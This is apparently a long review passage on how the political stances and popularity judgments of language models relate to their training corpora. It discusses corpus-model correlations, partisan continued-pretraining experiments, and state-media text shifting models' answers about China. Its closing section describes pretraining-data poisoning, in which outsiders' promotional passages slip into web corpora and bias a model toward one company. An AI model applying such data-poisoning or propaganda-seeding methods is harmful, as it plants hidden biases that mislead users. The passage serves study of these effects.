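Predictions about which social groups a base model will resemble have been less accurate. If educated, urban and fairly liberal people write a disproportionate share of the training text, a base model should match people like them best, but OpenAI's ada did not. However, near-random answers could have produced ada's scores, so the scores neither confirm nor refute the evidence about who writes the text.

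What people write about a subject may predict a model's opinions on it better than who the writers are. Dodge and colleagues tested a question-answering model built on T5, which was trained on C4, with questions that forced it to choose between two ethnic groups. It tended to link "Jewish" with good qualities and "Arab" with bad ones. In C4, 73.2 percent of the emotionally loaded words in paragraphs mentioning "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7 percent for "Arab". The difference was smaller in C4's articles from the *New York Times* and absent in those from Al Jazeera. Dodge and colleagues caution that they haven't shown a causal link, and a comparison of two groups is too small to establish a general pattern.

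Researchers can count the views in documents without identifying who wrote them. Ceron and colleagues did this, and checked their count by looking at where the documents came from. In RefinedWeb, a large open web corpus, they found about six times as many politically slanted documents from left-leaning news outlets as from right-leaning ones.

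## Whether model stances follow the stances in the corpus

Ceron and colleagues compared the political stances in several training corpora with those of the models trained on them. Across eight policy issues, the two correlated at 0.88 on average, where 1 means the scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated. This is good evidence that the corpora and the models lean the same way overall, but much weaker evidence for the diffuse-prior account's prediction that a model copies its corpus on each issue.

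### Counting slanted documents

The researchers picked three models with published corpora that don't overlap: OLMo 3 7B, Falcon 2 11B and Pythia 12B. OLMo 3's main corpus is Dolma 3, but the last tenth of its pretraining (the next-word training that produces a base model) used Dolmino 3, a smaller and more heavily filtered collection. Falcon 2 was trained on RefinedWeb, and Pythia on a deduplicated version of the Pile, an older corpus. Only OLMo 3's fine-tuning data was also released.

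Ceron and colleagues drew up to 500,000 random documents from Dolma 3 and up to 200,000 from most of the other corpora, leaving out the code and mathematics parts. Two language models, Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 4, labelled each English document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. If only one model labelled a document as left- or right-leaning, the researchers used that label. If one label was left-leaning and the other right-leaning, they used Gemma's.

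| Text | Used for | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Pretraining OLMo 3 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Last stage of pretraining OLMo 3 | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Pretraining Falcon 2 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pretraining Pythia | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Example dialogues | Supervised fine-tuning of OLMo 3 | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
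| Preference pairs | Preference fine-tuning of OLMo 3 | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

The samples are large enough that chance hardly affects these ratios. For Dolma 3, the 95 percent interval runs from 1.73 to 1.82. Classifier errors matter more. On 2,923 news articles labeled by human experts, the classifiers found 75 percent of the right-leaning articles but only 59 percent of the left-leaning ones. On 145 political documents from a training corpus, they found 89 percent of the right-leaning documents and 81 percent of the left-leaning ones. As Ceron and colleagues point out, missing more of the left-leaning documents probably makes the corpora look less left-leaning than they are.

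Neutral documents mislabelled as slanted could have the opposite effect. The classifiers labelled about 94 percent of the Dolma 3 documents neutral. If they also mislabelled one neutral document in a hundred as left-leaning, and none as right-leaning, then a quarter of the documents labelled left-leaning would be mistakes and the true ratio of left to right would be about 1.3. The test on corpus documents can't detect such mistakes, because it included no neutral documents. In the news test, the classifiers marked 14 percent of neutral articles as slanted. Neutral documents in the corpora should be easier to classify, since many are about subjects such as programming, cancer research and sport.

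The check by news outlet found about six left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one in RefinedWeb. Ceron and colleagues call this check classifier-free, but they applied it only to documents that the classifiers had already marked as slanted. Their list also contains 74 left-leaning outlets and 20 right-leaning ones, so the ratio would have been 3.7 even if every outlet had supplied the same amount of text. Still, all six collections lean left in the main count, and it would take a large, one-sided error to reverse that.

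Even accurate ratios of left-leaning to right-leaning documents would not show which side has more support on a particular issue. Both kinds cover subjects such as climate and relations with China, but left-leaning documents are more often about minority rights, renewable energy and affordable housing, and right-leaning ones about taxation, Christianity and gun laws. A corpus could contain more left-leaning documents simply because people write more about renewable energy than about guns.

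### Scoring each policy

To measure opinions on particular issues, Ceron and colleagues had another language model, GPT-5.4 mini, judge whether documents supported or opposed eight kinds of policy. Four are positions of the left: more environmental protection, a larger welfare state, an open foreign policy, and a "liberal society", meaning civil rights and protection for minorities. The other four are positions of the right: free markets, law and order, tight public spending and restricted migration. A corpus's stance on a policy is

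(S − O) / (S + O)

where S is the number of documents that support the policy and O is the number that oppose it. If 70 documents support a larger welfare state and 30 oppose it, the stance is 0.4. Documents that take no side don't count, however many there are. A long document also counts the same as a short one, although it contributes more to next-word training.

The researchers tested GPT-5.4 mini on 200 documents that two people had labelled. The two people agreed well about environmental protection (0.89 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) but much less about public spending (0.48). The model's precision, roughly the share of its labels that were correct, averaged 78 percent, ranging from 69 percent for law and order to 86 percent for migration.

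To measure the models' own stances, Ceron and colleagues used 239 statements from voting advice websites in seven European countries. These websites ask people about policies and tell them which party they are closest to. One statement is that childcare should be free for at least three days a week. The researchers wrote each statement in six versions: the original, three paraphrases, a negation and a version with the opposite meaning. They combined these with 12 different instructions and collected 30 answers to each of the 72 resulting prompts, or 2,160 answers per statement and about half a million per model. With so many prompts, no single wording can determine the result. The reversed versions also help to detect a model that agrees with everything, though they are only two of the six.

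A model's stance on a policy is the average of its responses to the relevant statements:

Stance = (1/n) Σ aⱼ rⱼ

Here n is the number of relevant statements the model answered, and rⱼ is its response to statement j, on a scale from −1 (always disagrees) to 1 (always agrees). The value of aⱼ is 1 if agreeing with the statement means supporting the policy, and −1 if it means opposing it. Suppose the welfare issue had three statements, two for a larger welfare state and one against. A model with responses of 0.6 and 0.2 to the statements in favour, and −0.4 to the one against, would have a stance of (0.6 + 0.2 + 0.4) / 3 = 0.4.

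### How closely the scores matched

The models mostly supported the left's policies and opposed the right's. The exception was Pythia, which slightly favoured restricted migration and had no clear stance on foreign policy or public spending. The base models' stances were rather weak. Pythia had no statistically significant stance on four of the eight issues, and the OLMo 3 and Falcon 2 base models had none on two of them.

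| Model | Text | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3, base | Dolma 3 | 0.92 | 0.62 to 0.99 |
| OLMo 3, base | Dolmino 3 | 0.91 | 0.59 to 0.98 |
| OLMo 3 after supervised fine-tuning | Example dialogues | 0.96 | 0.80 to 0.99 |
| OLMo 3 after preference fine-tuning | Preference pairs | 0.93 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| OLMo 3, final version | Preference pairs | 0.93 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| Falcon 2, base | RefinedWeb | 0.88 | 0.46 to 0.98 |
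| Pythia, base | The Pile | 0.66 | −0.09 to 0.93 |

Five of the seven pairs behind the average of 0.88 involve versions of OLMo 3. Counting each base model once, with its main corpus, gives an average of 0.82. The intervals are wide because each correlation is calculated from eight points. Pythia's interval includes zero, which Ceron and colleagues attribute to the model's many invalid answers. That explanation is plausible for an older model that doesn't follow instructions, but only two base models then show a clear match.

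Fine-tuning data contain less political text than the pretraining corpora, but that text is more one-sided. Compared with the four pretraining collections combined, the example dialogues had significantly stronger stances on five of the eight issues, and the preference pairs on three. Many of the slanted dialogues may be examples of how to refuse an offensive request rather than political arguments, since their frequent topics have keywords such as "stereotypes", "harmful" and "respectful". The preference pairs are harder to interpret because an overall left-to-right ratio doesn't show whether the preferred answers or the rejected ones lean left.

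The correlation between data and model rises only slightly with fine-tuning, from 0.91 to 0.96, and Ceron and colleagues conclude that the match already exists before fine-tuning. The base model leans in the same direction as its later versions, which supports their conclusion. But a correlation doesn't change if every stance doubles in strength, so the small rise can't show that fine-tuning had little effect on the model's opinions.

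### Thirty-two Supreme Court cases

*Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues, 2025) compared models' stances on 32 decided US Supreme Court cases with those in their training corpora and those of the public. A survey by the political scientists Jessee, Malhotra and Sen had asked between 1,500 and 2,158 Americans about each case. One question was whether states could ban religious gatherings during the COVID-19 pandemic. The Court ruled against such a ban, and 77 percent of Republicans and 29 percent of Democrats agreed with the ruling.

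The researchers put the same questions to eight fine-tuned models. They used three prompt formats, each with the options in both orders, and collected five answers to each version. A model's score for each case was the share of its 30 answers that agreed with the Court.

To score a corpus, they searched it for documents containing keywords about the case. For a case about execution by lethal injection, the keywords were "lethal injection", "capital punishment" and the names of the two parties. They kept documents of fewer than 4,000 words, which left between 57 and 2,005 per case in Dolma, an earlier version of OLMo 3's corpus. Llama 3 70B then rated each document from 1 to 5 on its support for an opinion about the case, or marked it as unrelated. They used the average rating as the corpus's position.

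The stances of OLMo-Instruct, a fine-tuned model from an earlier OLMo generation, had a correlation of 0.63 with those in Dolma. For a version with only supervised fine-tuning, the correlation was 0.57. Neither model's stances correlated significantly with the answers of the public, Democrats or Republicans. With 32 cases, the uncertainty range for the 0.63 correlation is about 0.36 to 0.80, so the match is real but leaves much of the variation between cases unexplained.

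A higher correlation with the corpus than with the public could be due to chance, and the usual test for comparing two correlations doesn't apply because both involve the same model. Xu and colleagues therefore used the Williams test, which takes this overlap into account. Let a be the correlation between model and corpus, b the correlation between model and people, c the correlation between corpus and people, and n the number of cases. In its standard form, the test calculates

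t = (a − b) √[ (n − 1)(1 + c) / ( 2K(n − 1)/(n − 3) + (a + b)²(1 − c)³/4 ) ]

with K = 1 − a² − b² − c² + 2abc. For 32 cases, t has to be about 2 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

Llama 3 70B's stances correlated at 0.53 with those in RedPajama, an open corpus, and at 0.48 with those of Democrats. If the correlation between RedPajama and Democrats is between 0 and 0.6, the t-statistic for the difference is only 0.2 to 0.4, so we can't tell which the model resembles more. GPT-4o and the two OLMo models matched Dolma, RedPajama and another web corpus, OSCAR, significantly better than they matched the human groups.

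OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4o's corpus, so the model's result shows only that it resembles web text in general. Xu and colleagues compared only the OLMo models with their exact training corpus. For the others, they used the nearest public substitute or had no corpus at all. Six of the eight models correlated significantly with Dolma, RedPajama and OSCAR. Xu and colleagues think this is because the corpora have similar leanings. The two exceptions were BLOOMZ, a multilingual model, and T0, an older model whose only significant correlation was with the public.

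So many models may also have matched the same corpora because of how the documents were rated. Llama 3 70B judged whether each document supported an opinion, and it may have been more likely to rate a document as supporting an opinion that it favours itself. The corpus scores would then partly reflect a language model's opinions, and other language models would tend to match them. Llama's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.68 with a human annotator's on a small sample (the paper gives the size as 80 documents in one place and 60 in another). The ratings therefore track the text, but they could still be considerably biased in this way. Dropping a random fifth of the documents made little difference, which rules out dependence on a few documents but not a bias in the ratings or in the keywords.

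All eight models had been fine-tuned, so the study can't show whether their opinions came from the corpus or from fine-tuning. Xu and colleagues looked for a correlation between model opinions and OLMo's fine-tuning data and found none. But the example dialogues contained relevant text for only 15 of the cases and the preference data for only 10, too few to rule out an influence.

### C4 and the popularity of names

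*From Data to Model in Bias* (2026) examined 15 political topics in C4, a filtered web corpus. A language model rated documents while role-playing people with different political views, to reduce the effect of any single viewpoint. The corpus leaned clearly left on gender equality, abortion and LGBTQ rights but was fairly balanced on economic topics.

Ceron and colleagues, by contrast, found opposition to free-market policy in every corpus they examined. Differences between the corpora may explain this, but RefinedWeb is also filtered web text, so the choice of topics and the method of rating documents probably matter too. If so, reasonable methods can find different economic stances in the same corpus.

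The C4 study also compared the stances in the corpus with models' answers. OwnYourAI's *Unveiling Political Bias in C4*, a commercial summary of the study, reports a correlation of 0.56 for Llama 3.2 3B and a statistically insignificant 0.40 for Gemma 3 4B. It also reports that Llama's answers leaned the same way as the corpus on 87 percent of topics, and Gemma's on 80 percent. But according to the summary, C4 leaned towards support on 80 percent of the topics, so a model that supported everything would have matched the corpus as often as Gemma did.

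Counting names avoids the problem of relying on a language model to judge what a document means. In *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) counted how often the names of 2,000 people, places, organisations, artworks and products appear in the 7.4 trillion tokens used to pretrain OLMo 3. They then asked two fine-tuned OLMo models which name in each of many pairs was more popular, and used the answers to rank the names.

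For the larger model, this ranking had an average correlation of 0.80 with the counts. Much of that correlation comes from how the researchers chose the names. For each of the five types, they sampled 5,000 names and kept the 200 most frequent and the 200 least frequent. A model that could only tell the frequent names from the rare ones, and ordered each group at random, would score 0.75.

The correlations within each half, 0.51 among the famous names and 0.31 among the obscure ones, are more informative. Visits to a name's Wikipedia page correlated less well with the counts, at 0.41 and 0.10. Mozafari and colleagues conclude that the models' judgments follow the training text more closely than they follow real popularity. Their published correlations don't quite establish this, because they compare the models' judgments and Wikipedia visits with the counts but not with each other.

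The result suggests that even after fine-tuning, a model reflects how often something appears across a huge number of documents. But how often a name appears is simpler than which side a text takes, and the models were asked to estimate popularity rather than give an opinion.

### How a shared lean can look like a match on every issue

The correlations that Ceron and colleagues report depend on how they scored the eight issues. A left-leaning corpus gets positive scores on the four left-wing policies and negative scores on the four right-wing ones, and so does a left-leaning model. These matching signs alone produce a high correlation, even if how strongly the corpus leans on each policy doesn't predict how strongly the model does. The invented scores below show this.

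| Policies | Corpus stances | Model stances |
|---|---|---|
| Four left-wing policies | 0.3, 0.5, 0.3, 0.5 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.5, 0.5 |
| Four right-wing policies | −0.3, −0.5, −0.3, −0.5 | −0.3, −0.3, −0.5, −0.5 |

The model and corpus stances correlate at 0.94, but only because both lean left. If the right-wing policies are scored by opposition instead of support, so that a positive number always means a lean to the left, no score is negative and the correlation falls to exactly zero.

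The real scores probably contain more information than that. Law and order, for example, had the weakest stance of any issue in nearly all of the text collections and models. But eight issues that mostly repeat one overall lean don't provide eight independent tests. Rescoring the issues in a single direction and recalculating the correlation would show how much of the match remains.

The Supreme Court study is less open to this objection. Democrats were far more likely to agree with the Court's liberal decisions than with its conservative ones, so a model that simply leaned left would have matched Democrats. The OLMo models did not match Democrats significantly, but they did match Dolma. Their resemblance to the corpus must therefore involve something more specific to each case, whether that is the content of the text or a bias they share with Llama 3 70B.

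The pretraining corpora also resemble one another. The four correlate at 0.96 on average, and RefinedWeb and the Pile correlate at 0.997. Falcon 2 was trained on RefinedWeb and correlates with it at 0.88. Given the 0.997 and 0.88 correlations, Falcon 2's correlation with the Pile, which it wasn't trained on, must be between 0.84 and 0.91. A match between a model and its own corpus therefore can't show that the model's opinions came from that corpus.

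The way the issues are scored also inflates these correlations between corpora, so the corpora may differ more than they appear to. On free-market policy, the stances in RefinedWeb and the Pile were roughly twice as strong as those in Dolma 3 and Dolmino 3. If a base model reproduces the stances in its corpus, Falcon 2 and Pythia should oppose free markets about twice as strongly as OLMo 3 does. Checking this would be a better test than a correlation over all eight issues, although Pythia's invalid answers would make it difficult for that model.

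Correlation also ignores how high or low the scores are. If a corpus has stances of −0.2, 0.1 and 0.4 on three policies and a model has stances of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, they correlate perfectly, even though the model is 0.4 higher on every policy and takes the opposite side on the first. The diffuse-prior account predicts that the two stances should roughly match. If 70 percent of the relevant documents that take a side support a policy, a base model should support it about 70 percent of the time, which puts both stances at 0.4. Measuring the average gap between the two scores would test this directly.

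Such a test would require fairly accurate scores, and every study of political stances here relied on language models to score the text. Random mistakes would usually weaken a correlation, so they can't explain a strong one, but mistakes that reflect leanings the models share can strengthen it. If the classifier tends to read ambiguous documents as supporting a view that language models generally favour, the corpus will look more like the models than it is. Ceron and colleagues' check against human labels limits how large this effect can be, but only 26 to 68 of their 200 documents take a side on any given policy.

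### The conflict with OpinionQA

All the corpora that Ceron and colleagues measured lean left, yet the base models in OpinionQA matched very conservative Americans slightly better than very liberal ones. If base models mirror left-leaning text, they should have matched liberals better.

The simplest explanation is that those base models were answering almost at random, which requires no assumption about the corpora. Random answers most closely match whichever group has the most evenly spread answers, so the slightly better match with conservatives would not be evidence about the training text.

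The two studies also measure political lean against different baselines. Ceron and colleagues count text as left-leaning when more documents take the left's side than the right's. OpinionQA counts a model as left-leaning when its answers are closer to those of liberals than to those of conservatives. Suppose 95 percent of very liberal people and 40 percent of very conservative people support a policy, and a model copies a corpus in which 64 percent of the documents support it. The corpus leans left, but the model is 31 points from the liberals and 24 from the conservatives. A mild left lean in the text can therefore bring a model closer to conservatives on policies that are popular with both sides.

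Differences in subject may also contribute. OpinionQA includes many questions about religion, family life and privacy, which the eight policy issues hardly cover. Even a base model that copied its corpus perfectly could lean one way on those questions and the other way on welfare or the environment.

It is less likely that the older models learned from conservative text. OpenAI and AI21 Labs never published the models' training corpora, so nobody can rule it out. But the four collections that Ceron and colleagues measured all lean left despite different filters, and GPT-3's developers gave extra weight to pages popular on Reddit, where liberals outnumbered conservatives by more than two to one.

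Fine-tuning can't be the only source of the left lean, at least in OLMo 3, whose base model already leaned left on most issues. In other models, fine-tuning seems to add a good deal to the lean, as in Aldahoul and colleagues' comparison. *Only a Little to the Left* (Faulborn, 2025) also found that fine-tuned models were generally further left, although the measures of bias were often unstable. These results are compatible with the corpus producing a weak left lean that fine-tuning strengthens.

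Researchers could settle much of the conflict with OLMo 3, because both its base version and its corpus, Dolma 3, are public. They would need to ask the base model the OpinionQA questions in many wordings and orders, and measure the stances in the corpus on those questions. Even a close match would only be a correlation. To show that the text causes the opinions, they would have to change the text and train the model again.

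## What happens when the training mix is changed

Unlike a correlation, an experiment can show that the training text causes a model's opinions. Researchers train copies of one model on texts that differ only in the views they express, then compare the copies' answers. If the answers differ more than they would between two training runs on the same text, the text must be the cause.

### Training afresh and training further

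The most direct experiment is to train several copies of a model from scratch, each on a different mix of text, but most researchers can't afford to do this with a large model. They usually rely on *continued pretraining*, which means training an existing model further to predict the next word in a chosen set of texts. The two methods can give very different results, even with the same texts.

Suppose a model's corpus contains a million passages that take a side on some policy, and 40 percent of them support it. If a researcher adds 10,000 supporting passages and trains a new model from scratch, the share in support rises only to 40.6 percent, and the diffuse-prior account predicts a similarly small change in the model's answers.

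If the researcher instead continues training the old model on the 10,000 passages alone, the old million no longer affect the loss. The model would have the lowest loss on the new text if it supported the policy every time, and each training step moves it towards that. It could end up supporting the policy anywhere between 40 and 100 percent of the time, depending on the number and size of the steps. Machine-learning researchers call this erosion of earlier learning "catastrophic forgetting".

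Continued pretraining can show that a kind of text can change a model's opinions, but it usually exaggerates the effect that text would have as a small part of a large corpus.

### Early experiments with partisan text

Two early experiments used models that are tiny by current standards and no longer in use. For the earlier one, Jiang, Beeferman and colleagues (2022), in *CommunityLM*, collected 4.7 million tweets from Americans who followed Democratic politicians but no Republican ones, and the same number from Americans who did the reverse. They trained separate copies of GPT-2 on each side's tweets. Some copies started from OpenAI's finished model and others from scratch. (The researchers call the former "fine-tuning", but it is continued pretraining in the sense used here, since the text consists of ordinary tweets.)

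The researchers compared the copies with an American National Election Studies survey from April 2020, in which 3,080 adults rated 16 public figures and 14 groups from 0 to 100. Each copy completed phrases such as "Joe Biden is the" a thousand times, and a classifier scored the completions as positive, neutral or negative. The researchers used these scores to predict which party's supporters would rate each name higher. The table gives the share of correct predictions for the best of four phrasings.

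| Source of the prediction | Correct |
|---|---|
| Two copies, each trained further on one side's tweets | 97% |
| Two copies, each trained from scratch on one side's tweets | 91% |
| The original GPT-2, with "As a Democrat" or "As a Republican" in the prompt | 77% |
| One copy trained further on both sides' tweets, with the same prompts | 53% |
| One copy trained from scratch on both sides' tweets, with the same prompts | 55% |
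| Always predicting Democrats | 70% |

Copies of the same model expressed different opinions after further training on either Democratic or Republican tweets. The Democratic copy completed "Dr. Fauci is a" with "hero" 10 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for the Republican copy, which wrote "hero" less often than "liar" or "joke".

The models' ratings of Andrew Yang, a Democratic presidential candidate, matched the tweets better than they matched the views of the people surveyed. Both copies rated him highly. In the survey, he ranked only eleventh of the 16 public figures among Democrats and eighth among Republicans. But when Jiang and colleagues scored the tweets that mentioned him, he ranked first among Democrats and third among Republicans.

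However, the match is less impressive as evidence of a diffuse prior. The copies were trained on every tweet ten times, and in one check, about two-thirds of the tweets they generated already appeared in the training data. The predictions also didn't require a language model, since scoring the tweets that contained each surname got 93 percent of them right.

The single copy trained on both sides' tweets did worse than always predicting Democrats. Jiang and colleagues conjecture that the two sides' sentiments cancelled out. That would explain neutral answers to a prompt without a party label, but under the mixture formula, the label should have separated the sides. Perhaps few tweets begin "As a Democrat, I think", so the label gave the model little information about whose tweets to imitate.

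Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, measured how far a model's politics move when it is trained further on political text. They gathered left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning text from news outlets and from Reddit, making six collections of similar size, and removed text that a classifier marked as hateful. They then trained GPT-2 and RoBERTa, which fills in missing words instead of writing text, further on each collection. They gave the resulting models the Political Compass quiz, whose two scores run from −10 (left or liberal) to 10 (right or conservative).

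Left-leaning text generally moved the models to the left and right-leaning text moved them to the right. The largest reported change was in RoBERTa's social score, which went from 2.97 to −3.03 after training on left-leaning Reddit posts. Most changes were much smaller:

| Text used to train RoBERTa further | Average change, social score | Average change, economic score |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 1.60 | 0.61 |
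| News | 0.64 | 0.90 |

If the Reddit average covers three collections, the six-point change alone would make it 2.0, so some changes in opposite directions have probably cancelled out. Feng and colleagues suggest that Reddit had more influence on social views because people there argue more about social issues, while news outlets often report on the economy. This would fit the mixture formula, since text should mainly affect answers on the subjects it discusses.

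The researchers also tried to make RoBERTa politically extreme by training it on more partisan text and for more passes. Its economic score stayed near the centre, and its social score changed somewhat but did not approach either end of the scale. In the example of the 10,000 passages, longer training should keep moving the model towards the new text. But training on left-leaning newspapers would have a more limited effect, because they don't take the left's side in every sentence and their articles seldom resemble the quiz prompt, where RoBERTa had to fill the gap in "I ___ with this statement".

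Röttger and colleagues later showed that the quiz is a poor instrument, but the training text also affected how well the models detected hate speech. Feng and colleagues trained four of the RoBERTa versions on this task, using the same examples for each. The versions previously trained on left-leaning text were one to two percentage points more accurate on hate speech against Black people than those previously trained on right-leaning text.

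### Text from the Chinese state

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) is the most thorough attempt to trace a viewpoint from its source to the answers of commercial models. It reports six linked studies, five of them about China, on whether government control of the media affects what models say about governments.

The researchers first searched the 189 million Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, an open multilingual corpus, for what they call state-coordinated text. They looked for long stretches of wording that matched either of two collections: about 530,000 newspaper articles that followed scripts from the central government, and about 200,000 articles from an official app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought.

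About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 percent, matched, which is about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. The share ranged from 3 to 24 percent among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, and was close to the overall rate for football and the weather. Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so most of this text had spread to other parts of the web, where a count of documents by publisher would have missed it.

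In the next study, which is also descriptive, researchers looked for signs that commercial models had memorised the text. They picked 1,000 20-word phrases typical of state-coordinated text and gave each model the first ten words of each phrase. The models completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the rest of CulturaX, so they had probably been trained on the phrases. The percentages don't measure how much state-coordinated text the models were trained on, because the researchers deliberately chose phrases that a model was likely to memorise.

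Only the third study changed the training text. Waight and colleagues continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, a Meta model that had seen very little Chinese, on one of three sets of Chinese documents:

- news articles that the government had scripted;
- other articles from state-controlled media, on similar topics and from the same period;
- ordinary Chinese web pages from CulturaX.

All the versions then received the same fine-tuning in English. GPT-4o judged whether their answers to 144 questions about China were more favourable to the Chinese government than those of a version that had received only the fine-tuning.

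After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80 percent of the time when asked in Chinese. Training on the other two sets also made its answers more favourable, but by less, so some of the effect comes from training on Chinese text of any kind. Comparing the scripted articles with the unscripted ones gives better evidence of the scripts' effect, because those two sets are similar in subject and date.

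Changing the training text could reverse a model's answer. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes. After training on 64,000 scripted articles, it answered that China is a democratic country. After training on the same number of ordinary web pages instead, it still answered that China is an autocracy.

This is causal evidence that such text can change a model's opinions, but it doesn't measure how much the text has changed any commercial model. The articles came last in Llama 2's training, and Waight and colleagues warn that later text probably has more influence than earlier text. They also adjusted only a small set of values added to the model, and they don't know how closely the procedure resembles how companies train their models.

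### The language of a prompt selects a slice of the corpus

The language of a prompt narrows down the relevant text more than almost any other clue in it. Suppose 2 percent of the text about a government is in its country's own language, and 80 percent of that text is favourable, compared with 30 percent of the rest. Overall, 31 percent of the text is favourable. But a model that relied entirely on text in the prompt's language would be favourable 80 percent of the time in the local language and 30 percent in others.

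If the government published enough favourable text to increase the local-language part of the corpus by half, support in the model's local-language answers would rise to 87 percent. Support in the corpus as a whole would rise by less than one point, so a researcher who looked only at the whole corpus would struggle to explain the change in the model.

Waight and colleagues asked commercial models the same questions in Chinese and English, then translated the answers so that each pair appeared in one language. Nine research assistants, who did not know which language each answer had come from, judged which was more favourable to the country, leader or institution in question. For GPT-3.5's answers about China, the assistants chose the one from the Chinese prompt 75.3 percent of the time. For questions about other countries, they chose it 52.8 percent of the time, which is close to chance,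 so the model was not simply more positive in Chinese.

With language models as judges, the figures for China were 72.6 percent for GPT-3.5, 84.0 percent for GPT-4o, and, for two Anthropic models, 68.8 percent for Claude Sonnet and 88.2 percent for Claude Opus. The fifth study found the same pattern in real users' questions, taken from chatbot logs and two Chinese question-and-answer sites. These models are older, but the researchers say they repeated the main audit with the newest models available when the article came out.

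In these audits, the researchers changed only the language of the question, so the language caused the difference in answers. They didn't control the models' training text. State-coordinated text may explain the difference, but people who write in Chinese may also view China more favourably for other reasons, and censorship removes criticism. Companies may also have fine-tuned their models less thoroughly in Chinese. The continued-pretraining study makes state-coordinated text a plausible explanation but can't rule out the others.

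The sixth study looked beyond China, at 37 countries that are each home to at least 70 percent of the speakers of their national language. The researchers asked four commercial models about each country in that language and in English, and compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index. The less free a country's media were, the more the models tended to favour its government in the local language relative to English. This is a correlation, and countries with little press freedom differ from the others in many ways, including how much text exists in their languages. However, the pattern largely persisted when the researchers replaced English with Spanish or Chinese, and it did not appear in questions about the United States and China, which suggests that the models aren't just more positive in certain languages in general.

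The answers of Anthropic's 2023 model hardly changed with the language of the questions, but that test covered social attitudes in general. The influence of a government's media is more likely to appear in answers to questions about that government.

Training text in one language can also change a model's answers in other languages. The scripted articles were in simplified Chinese, but they affected Llama 2's answers in traditional Chinese and Japanese and, to a lesser extent, in Korean. These languages share some tokens with simplified Chinese. English answers changed as well.

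The share of text that comes from state media varies widely by language. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* reports that state media supply 17.8 percent of the Uyghur pages in FineWeb-2, 8.3 percent of the Turkmen pages and 7.8 percent of the Belarusian pages, but only 1.0 percent of the Russian pages and 0.2 percent of the Chinese pages. These figures include editorially independent public broadcasters, which account for all of the 7.7 percent for Norwegian Nynorsk. They count only pages on the outlets' own sites, so the total amount of state text could be several times higher if reposting is as common as it seems to be in the Chinese part of CulturaX.

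State media, including editorially independent outlets, supplied 0.36 percent of FineWeb's English pages in 2013 and 0.19 percent in 2025. The share of those pages that came from outlets under government editorial control rose from 39 to 93 percent. These figures apply the researchers' 2025 classification of outlets to every year; with the 2022 version, the share rose from 33 to 82 percent. Multiplying the 2025-version figures shows that controlled outlets went from about 0.14 to 0.18 percent of all English pages, while independent ones fell from about 0.22 to 0.01 percent. The researchers attribute the sharp change after 2024 to publishers that began blocking crawlers. The mix can therefore shift towards one viewpoint without anyone writing more in its favour.

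Some developers try to remove propaganda from their training text. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes a model covering 34 European languages, whose developers excluded websites known for Russian propaganda. They still found strongly anti-Western and anti-Ukrainian material in the remaining text, so they sorted the Russian documents by topic and deleted the groups about geopolitics, history, war and LGBT subjects, about 5 percent of the total. Deleting whole topics also removes text by Russian writers who oppose the war, so it may reduce the amount of opinion on a subject more than it changes the balance of views. To test this, researchers would need to compare the model with one trained on the unfiltered text.

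### Whether opinions move in proportion

The diffuse-prior account predicts that a model's opinion changes in proportion to a view's share of the relevant text, which may be a tiny part of the corpus. The opinion can therefore seem to respond very unevenly to the view's share of the whole corpus.

Suppose a corpus of 100 million passages contains only 100 that compare two car makers, and they favour each maker equally often. Someone then adds passages that all favour the first maker.

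| Passages added | Share of the whole corpus | Relevant passages that favour the first maker |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50% |
| 100 | 0.0001% | 75% |
| 1,000 | 0.001% | 95% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 99.5% |

The first 100 passages raise support by 25 points. Adding 10,000 raises it by about 50, only twice as much, because hardly any of the text on the topic is then opposed. A model that copied these frequencies correctly would therefore respond strongly to a tiny share of the corpus and barely respond further to a much larger one.

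In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) report a curve of this general shape. Their main concern is security, and they estimate that text outsiders add to ordinary web pages can get through crawling and filtering into training corpora. To test its effect, they trained small models from scratch on normal web text mixed with a very small, controlled share of passages that favoured one company over a rival. They then measured whether the models assigned higher probability to new statements favouring that company than to the same statements with the names swapped.

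Without the added passages, the models favoured the company slightly more than half the time. In the largest model, the smallest share of added text raised this by 11 percentage points, and a share a hundred times larger raised it by 19. In the smallest model, the same hundredfold increase raised the effect about sixfold, from 3 points to nearly 19. In both models, the effect grew far less than the share of added text did.

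The mixture formula predicts this flattening, but at a higher level. When their share was largest, the added passages probably outnumbered all other comparisons of the two companies, so the models should have favoured the company they promoted nearly every time. The models did so in little more than 70 percent of cases.

Repetition may explain the gap. Graf and colleagues used a small set of passages, so a larger share meant more copies of the same sentences. A model can lower its loss on a repeated sentence by memorising it, without forming a general preference for the company. Thousands of different writers making the same point in their own words might have had more effect. The experiment didn't test this, because it varied the number of copies but not the number of different passages.

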